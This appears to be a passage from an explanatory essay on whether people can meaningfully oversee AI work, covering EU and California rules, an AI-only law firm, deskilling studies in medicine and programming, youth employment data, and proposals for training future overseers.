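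The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% of false matches will get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people comparing the same photographs are likely to make some of the same mistakes. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can be especially damaging.

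None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

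A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to buy early and then avoid major upgrades. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

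The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary tax advice or contract drafting, so the head of the advisory firm would have no duties under these two articles even if she worked in the EU. The 2028 date would probably apply to a diagnostic system like AMIE if Google sold it in the EU as a medical device.

### California's demand for matching expertise

California passed SB 1120 in 2024, amid complaints that health insurers were using algorithms to refuse care. Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary. The law lets them use AI in that process, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual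 circumstances. California already required human reviewers to have this competence, and SB 1120 made it clear that software can't replace them.

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing an expensive drug for a patient with Crohn's disease. A gastroenterologist could clearly make the decision. A primary care physician who knew the disease and the drug well enough might also be able to, because the law doesn't require the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. Someone without a clinical licence could not, however good her general judgement was.

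California therefore allows a reviewer to handle a broad range of cases, but only those the reviewer is competent to judge. This would suit the generalist-specialist whom Kocher and colleagues propose, but not an expert generalist who moved between medicine, law and finance.

The law also concentrates clinicians' time on preventing wrong denials. AI can approve a request without a clinician, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Careful review matters more for denials, because a wrong one can leave a patient without treatment she needs.

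A reviewer's competence is of little use if they barely look at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to disagree with the software. Cigna disputed the report and pointed out that the patients had already received the care. SB 1120 should prevent bulk refusals because it requires reviewers to consider each patient's circumstances, but it sets no minimum review time.

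### Garfield, the AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first law firm to provide services purely through AI. The firm, Garfield, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a case proceeds:

1. The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the debtor is solvent.
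2. Garfield drafts a polite reminder for £2, or a formal letter threatening legal action for £7.50.
3. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks the client for any missing information and drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can issue a claim, respond to the defence, and prepare the documents and written argument for trial.

Garfield must get the client's approval for every step. It can't propose relevant case law, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority considers invented cases a high risk with language models. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

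Two people with different knowledge can therefore check the work. The client knows what she agreed with the customer and whether she did the job, while a lawyer knows the law and court procedure, so neither has to judge the other's subject. An organisation can sometimes get breadth by combining people like this instead of looking for one person with all the necessary knowledge.

At launch, Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, checked every document the system produced. He planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he was confident in the results. The team of about 15 included four solicitors and a barrister. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, a lawyer still checked documents written with a language model before they went out. Garfield combines the language model with a conventional rule-based program, which has overall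 control and makes invented content much less likely.

Garfield has since won its first trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield did the legal work up to the trial, including four witness statements and a response to the customer's counterclaim. A human barrister then argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The outcome depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. Users had started more than 600 claims by then, and the firm says it had recovered or resolved over £500,000.

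Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that no lawyer handled the work before the trial, which is hard to reconcile with Young's description of lawyers checking the documents. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment is unpublished. One win doesn't reveal much about the quality of 600 claims, particularly when a barrister presented the case.

Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to adjust Garfield's work, so "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". But the number of changes alone can't show whether the lawyers do more harm than good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents contain errors and the lawyer changes 10 documents. She may have fixed every error, or she may have missed them all and spoiled 10 good documents. Garfield could find out which by planting errors and having a second lawyer assess her changes. Young could be right, but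 he has a commercial interest in needing fewer lawyers.

An English solicitor's qualification isn't limited to one field, so a solicitor with a broad practice could lawfully answer for Garfield's output if she was competent in small claims. A non-solicitor couldn't take that final responsibility but might do much of the checking. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* that people without authorisation may conduct litigation under an authorised person's supervision, according to Miller and Nelson (2026), who acted for one of the parties. The insurance broker Marsh explains that some matters need approval before each step and others need lighter control. The ruling was about human staff, so it doesn't settle how closely a solicitor must supervise AI.

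The SRA has also become more concerned about AI in the rest of the profession. In August 2026 it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to all the firms and individuals it regulates. The SRA stresses that individuals remain responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. According to the New Law Journal, it had received 42 reports of possible misuse in about a year, and it is investigating inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. That count includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so it is a poor guide to how often solicitors let AI errors through.

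### Authors who must explain the work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. STOC can't rely on a professional licence to show who is competent, and its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules are experimental and allow both authors and reviewers to use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 papers, while the previous two editions had drawn about 800.

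This approach is unusually open to generalists because it tests whether a person understands a particular piece of work rather than whether she holds a qualification. Someone from another field could use AI to produce a proof, study it until she could explain it, and submit it. That would demand much more of her than signing her name, and specialists could judge from the video how well she understood the proof.

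But a person can clearly explain an argument with a hidden gap, and AI can write her script. Viewers of a recording also can't ask her questions. If the head of the advisory firm recorded an explanation of Anna's tax advice, she could correctly explain why both sale dates qualify and never mention the deadline. A colleague who asked what would happen if Anna waited another year would be more likely to expose the problem. The conference hasn't taken place yet, so it is too early to tell how well the videos work.

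### Responsibility without enough control

All of these rules make people or organisations responsible for AI's work, but the overseers may not be able to prevent its mistakes. A human operator may then take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

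In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Uber had also cut its test-car crews from two people to one, and the remaining safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

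Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control and wasn't merely a scapegoat, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had relied on her to stay alert through long periods when almost nothing happened. Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people can't do this. Uber had also removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted.

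A doctor who reviews AMIE's work could end up in a similar position, because she remains accountable even if she is unlikely to notice what the AI left out. An airline captain, by contrast, is responsible for the aircraft and crew but also has command of them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions. Others stressed that officials were free to overrule the algorithm, or required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies help governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a person makes an algorithm seem safer than it is. Agencies and software suppliers can then shift the blame for harm to front-line staff.

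Green studied written policies rather than how agencies carried them out, and much of the research he drew on involved simpler algorithms than today's AI. Still, more recent experiments with doctors and non-specialists have also found that people miss many of an AI system's errors. Green wants agencies to submit evidence that their proposed oversight works for public review and approval before they adopt an algorithm. The EU's rules are weaker on this point, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a deployer to measure what share of errors its overseers catch.

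### Does checking defeat the purpose of using AI?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) study British policing and think that human review of general-purpose AI there is often incoherent as well as difficult.

They accept that human review can work with narrow tools. A facial recognition tool, for example, estimates how likely it is that two photographs show the same person, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. An officer can decide what to do without repeating the calculation, by considering facts the tool doesn't have, such as whether the suspect was in prison at the time.

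A general-purpose model can instead write the analysis the officer would have written. To find an error in it, she has to know the right analysis already, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out herself, which is the job the AI was supposed to save her from doing. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full savings and meaningful oversight.

Suppose an AI system condenses 40 witness statements into two pages for a detective and leaves out a remark that contradicts the rest. Everything in the summary may be true, and the detective can discover the omission only by going back to the statements. Asking the AI to explain its summary may not help, because a model's stated reasons often don't reflect what produced its answer.

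Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can solve this by checking only high-stakes work. A summary of an incident may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. A force also can't simply ask experts to approve a system in advance, because experts lack agreed methods for testing such open-ended output.

If this argument is right, it poses a bigger problem for expert generalists than for specialists, who at least know how to redo the work if they have to. A generalist working outside her own fields would first have to learn the subject.

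Relins and Birks' argument is convincing for long summaries and omissions, but not as a general rule. Checking can take much less effort than producing the work, as it did when the g-AMIE overseers corrected invented details. Garfield's lawyer can check the amount of a claim against an invoice in seconds.

The argument also treats oversight as all or nothing. The detective might reread only the five statements that matter most to the charge, which would save most of the time and might still catch the most dangerous omissions. She won't find everything, and she needs experience to choose the right five, but this could be better than accepting the summary or ignoring it.

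Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have good ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. They also want an independent body with the power to regulate its use, and they prefer narrow tools wherever these can do the job.

### Giving overseers a realistic job

Relins and Birks count a system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, so Garfield would qualify. But the range of tasks may matter more than the type of model to the person checking the work. Garfield handles one kind of dispute under one set of court rules, and its clients provide the relevant facts. That makes its mistakes easier to anticipate than those of a system that writes whatever a police officer asks for.

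The SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, in February 2026, which analyses immigration cases using fixed rules and flags those that need human judgement. One lawyer told Thomas that such a system might not recognise when the facts trigger an exception that the rules don't cover. Anna's missing deadline was a similar failure. Limiting a system's scope helps only if somebody has defined the limits well, which usually takes a specialist. The limits can also change, and Young has already suggested extending Garfield to claims about housing repairs.

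Overseers also need the authority to stop the work. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, the article requires the deployer to suspend use. European Commission guidance summarises the deployer's duty in this case as informing the provider and authorities.

 This matters because an overseer who raises a problem needs to know that her employer will act on it.

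A stop button is of little use if the overseer notices the problem too late. Garfield's arrangement is safer here because nothing happens until the client approves it. Firms could likewise require approval for actions they can't undo, such as sending money or filing a claim, and let AI agents carry out reversible steps without asking. That would also reduce approval fatigue. An employee may still hesitate to stop a profitable system if her manager treats every false alarm as a mistake.

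She also needs enough time for each case. If the head of the advisory firm can spend five hours a day on reviews and a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can review 20 files a day. If AI produces 100, the firm needs four more reviewers or must send out 80 files without a proper check. None of the four sets of rules sets a minimum time per case. STOC's limit of five papers per author comes closest, because it restricts how much work one person can claim to understand.

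Sampling lets a firm use fewer reviewers, as Young planned to do at Garfield. If a lawyer reads 60 randomly chosen documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 5%, even if she never misses an error. If she catches only 60% of the errors she reads, it could be as high as about 8%. Reviewing riskier documents should find more errors, but the firm would also need a random sample to learn how common errors are in the rest. Sampling also doesn't protect a client whose faulty document nobody read.

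Making the deploying firm pay for mistakes would give it a reason to provide the time, training and authority that overseers need. The SRA's insurance requirement helps ensure that clients can get compensation. The AI Act's fines also fall on companies, not on the employees they assign to oversight, but they don't compensate the people harmed.

Liability has less effect when clients, like Anna, might never trace a loss back to the advice. Regular checks with planted errors would reveal weak oversight sooner, and an insurer could require them before covering the firm.

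Overseers should still answer for their own carelessness, or they might have too little reason to pay attention. In the Tempe crash, that would mean holding Vasquez responsible for looking at her phone, and Uber for disabling the automatic braking and leaving her alone in the car.

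## Where new overseers would get their judgement

None of these rules covers how a person becomes competent to oversee AI. The head of the advisory firm probably learned tax by preparing other people's returns for years, and AI now does that work for her. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession gives the example of a first-year lawyer who spends weeks reading thousands of documents for a business deal and learns what normal clauses look like and where risks are often hidden. Ten years later, she may notice a missing clause because she has seen it in so many other contracts.

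In July 2026 Brookings argued that the productivity gains from AI are partly borrowed, because they come mainly from people who built their judgement before AI existed. When those people retire, fewer successors will have had the same practice. An employer may not notice that juniors are getting less practice, because a memo a junior writes with AI can look identical to one she wrote alone. Each firm can also hope to hire experienced people from its rivals, but this fails if every firm has stopped training juniors.

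In the same month, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argued that overseers get less practice as AI improves, as Bainbridge had argued about automated plants. The Forum's test of real oversight is whether the person could still do the job without the AI. That would be a hard test for expert generalists, who are supposed to judge some work they couldn't have produced.

Neither article measures how much skill people are losing, and the old training was often poor. According to Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), junior lawyers got inconsistent supervision and very uneven feedback.

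### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details.

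The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. So about six more patients in every 100 may have gone home with an adenoma that the doctors would have found before.

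The drop is large, but nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is short enough for seasonal changes to matter.

A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

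| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI.

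This doesn't rule out deskilling. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors may also have had little chance to become dependent on the AI, since it didn't improve their results. Together, the two studies make deskilling a serious possibility but not an established effect.

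### What programmers learn when AI helps

These doctors already knew how to do colonoscopies. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI to do something new. They ran the study through a research programme at Anthropic and recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

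The programmers who had used AI scored 17% lower, or about two letter grades. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skills that matter most for oversight. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

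How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Four people had it write everything, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, fixed their own mistakes, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask questions.

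The trial is especially relevant to expert generalists, who regularly have to work in unfamiliar fields. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and even in this group, people without AI scored higher on average. General experience apparently didn't make up for the practice that those using AI had missed.

However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged them from studying the AI's code. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because a person using one has even less to do.

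Another randomised experiment found a smaller effect in simple mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people practised fraction problems with or without AI. Once the AI was gone, those who had used it solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others.

Better-designed AI help may avoid most of the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse later without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely removed this disadvantage. Brookings accepts that such tutors can work but notes that most students use AI systems that simply give them the answer.

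### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

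Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

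There are good reasons to suspect that AI is a cause of the gap. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work and exposure to interest rates. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Adjusting for education changes the result most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to about 9 points, and is only weakly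 significant, after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates. AI may also be replacing what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, says other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites an October 2026 article from Germany's Institute for Employment Research whose title is a qualified all-clear for career starters.

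Even if AI caused the whole gap, a smaller intake wouldn't necessarily mean too few overseers, because a profession may need fewer senior people if AI lets each of them handle more work. The risk is that firms are cutting their intake now without knowing how many experienced people they will need in 15 years.

### The bargain between novices and experts

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) explains why firms might stop training people even when the training would be worthwhile. A novice usually can't afford to pay an expert to teach her, and the expert can't rely on a promise to pay later. Instead, the novice earns less than she produces for a while, and the expert keeps the difference. Garicano's article *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, gives the example of an American law firm that can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review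 contracts.

AI affects this bargain in two ways. It makes the simplest work nearly worthless, so a novice has less to pay with. But it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the expert more knowledge to sell. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with a ratio:

output of a fully trained person using AI ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI

If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. Below *e*, training gets shorter and less profitable, and further advances in AI could end it.

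A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the trainee works unpaid for *T* years and then produces *X* a year for herself. Both she and the expert discount the future at a rate *r*. She can leave at any time and live off what she has learned so far, so the expert has to teach her slowly enough that staying is always worth at least as much as leaving. Her output then starts at *X* × *e*^(−*rT*) and rises gradually to *X*. In present value, the expert earns

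*T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*)

which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. At that length, the trainee's output starts at *X*/*e*. If AI alone produces less than this, it doesn't disturb the bargain. If AI produces a larger amount *A*, the trainee must already know enough to produce *A* when she starts, and the training shrinks to ln(*X*/*A*)/*r* years.

The table uses invented outputs and a discount rate of 20%.

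| AI alone, per year | Fully trained person with AI, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | $228,000 |
| $250,000 | $750,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $1,380,000 |

In the third row, AI is nearly as good as a fully trained person, so the expert has little left to sell. If recruiting and settling in a trainee cost $300,000, the expert would stop taking trainees. In the last row, AI is as good as in the third, but it makes trained people so productive that training is more profitable than in any other row.

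The expert generalist could do well or badly in this model. If AI lets one person do the work of a tax adviser, a lawyer and an analyst, her output when fully trained might be very high. But her skills would also be useful to many other employers. Firms have long worried that rivals will hire away the people they train, and breadth makes this more likely. The model also measures only how much people produce, and a trainee could produce more than AI on average and still be bad at catching its mistakes.

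*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, people learn from the tasks they do, while managers use AI to create new tasks. Where people can learn a lot at work, cheap AI can lead to either of two outcomes. In one, managers keep creating new work for beginners, who learn from it and become good managers themselves. In the other, firms automate nearly all beginners' work, and hardly anyone learns. A single firm has no reason to consider how its choices affect the skills of the whole workforce, so the economy can get stuck in the bad outcome. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones. This is a theory, and we can't tell from it which way today's economy is heading.

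### Can breadth come first?

If training has to be shorter, one option is to teach future overseers a little of everything and skip the years in one field. Rayo seems to lean this way in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). He says that the more people learn of the fundamental principles of different disciplines, the better they will direct AI and judge its output. He wants universities to teach these principles so that graduates are more useful than AI when they start work.

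Principles help most where fields share them, as with the software systems in Thoughtworks' workshops. But judgement also depends on details that no general principle supplies. In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) imagine a student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and logical, but it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust, so the plan would almost certainly fail. A student who understood statistics, economics and biology could still miss these problems if she had never seen how a vaccination campaign works in a poor region.

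*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a specialist, called Maya in the paper, who broadened her skills. She had 15 years' experience in restaurant accounting when her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in software she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, and it didn't work. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to teach her the steps and comparing its results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed, for example, when it gave her figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for.

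Maya could judge the dashboard without being a programmer because she already knew what the numbers should be. Someone with no experience in accounting or programming would have had nothing to compare the numbers with. But her accounting knowledge wouldn't have helped her spot a security flaw in the code. She also needed help from other people, including a financial controller in Mexico City who showed her how to organise the data. Maya is one success from a project that Rousse or Scapini led, so we can't tell from her story how often this approach works.

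Rousse and Scapini rely on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which beginners follow rules and experts see what to do because they have met so many similar situations. The psychologist Fernand Gobet instead thinks that experts recognise patterns stored in memory and use them to search for an answer. On either view, people become experts by seeing many cases in one field. New overseers would therefore more plausibly gain judgement by learning one field deeply and then adding others than by starting with breadth. No experiment seems to have compared the two orders.

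### Four ways to train an overseer

Rousse and Scapini propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which a novice would work with AI from early on, but under a human mentor. She would compare the AI's output with examples she knows to be right and work out for herself why it failed, and the mentor would explain why a piece of work is good or bad. Employers would reserve some jobs for novices and give them limited tasks with real consequences. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests something similar for call centres, where beginners would start by supervising and correcting AI. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this instead of just hiring fewer juniors.

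Nobody has tested Rousse and Scapini's full proposal, but a small Polish study is somewhat encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had first trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

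The second option is regular practice without AI, which the World Economic Forum wants employers to require. Catalini and colleagues also suggest separating practice from paid work, as law schools do with mock trials. The experiments with programmers and fractions support practising without AI when learning something new, but they don't show how much practice an experienced person needs to keep a skill.

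Having someone work without AI is also the best way to find out what they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did on their own. An employer who looked only at a trainee's AI-assisted work could therefore promote her too early.

A third approach is to give trainees AI output with planted errors and see what they catch. The shared libraries of AI failures that Rousse and Scapini suggest would supply material. Researchers have used known errors to measure how well people oversee AI, but there is little evidence that practising on them improves oversight, and in Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Trainees might learn to spot only the kinds of errors their teachers plant.

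The exercises would have to include plenty of correct work, or trainees would learn to change everything. Some of the errors should be omissions, which overseers have often missed. A mentor could start with correct advice to Anna, delete the sentence about the deadline in August 2027, and see whether the trainee asks what happens if the sale is delayed. Slipping some of these files into ordinary work would also help, because people look harder when they know they are being tested.

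The last option is rotation, in which a trainee spends time in tax, then in contracts, then in investments. It is the most direct way to produce breadth, and hospitals already move junior doctors between departments. But Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that a trainee who gives her work to AI could finish every task in a department without learning the field. Each rotation would probably need to begin with a period of work without AI.

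| | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship with AI and a mentor | Six Polish doctors; a guided tutor in school mathematics | Takes up experts' time |
| Practice without AI | Randomised experiments on learning | Nobody knows how much is enough |
| Planted errors | Useful for measuring oversight, but largely untested as training | May teach only the errors planted |
| Rotation across fields | No direct test with AI | Trainees may let AI do the learning for them |

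### An illustrative training path

The path below illustrates one way to combine the four methods for someone who might one day run the advisory firm. Nobody has tested it, and the pass marks are invented.

| Stage | Work | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One field, by hand | Prepares tax files without AI | Completes new files alone to the standard of a junior tax preparer |
| 2. The same field, with AI | Forms her own view, then reviews the AI's work with a mentor | In 60 files, catches 16 of 20 planted errors and spoils no more than 1 of 40 correct files |
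| 3. A second field | Repeats stages 1 and 2 with contracts | Passes both tests again in contract work |
| 4. Unfamiliar work | Decides which files she can judge and which need a specialist | Refers nearly all the files that need a specialist, and few that don't |
| 5. Signing off | Approves work in the fields where she has passed | Repeats the tests every year, including one without AI |

The path starts with depth because the later stages depend on it. Stage 4 tests whether she knows the limits of her knowledge, which matters more as she moves further from her training. She would qualify separately in each field, as pilots do for each type of aircraft and as doctors would under the domain certificates that Kocher and colleagues suggest. In stage 2 she would also need to learn how AI systems fail. The 13 experts interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications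 for Health Professions Education* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) wanted every health professional who uses AI to know this.

A single test would give only a rough estimate of how reliably someone catches errors. Someone who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Catching 64 of 80 over four tests would narrow the range to about 70% to 88%.

The pass mark would also have to rise as AI improves. A trainee who barely passes stage 2 reduces total errors only if the AI gets more than about 3% of files wrong.

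Cost may be the biggest obstacle. In stage 1, the trainee spends months or years on work that AI could do almost for free, which is what breaks the bargain in Garicano and Rayo's model. To help cover the cost, she could accept lower pay for some years after she qualifies, or the government could offer loans or grants. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Industries could also share the cost, so that a firm loses less when a rival hires someone it has trained.

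Before spending that money, a group of firms could test this path by training some people along it and others in tax alone for the same length of time. Both groups would then check the same AI-written tax files, contracts and investment plans, with known errors among them. If the broader group caught fewer tax errors and did little better on the rest, the firms would be better off training specialists.
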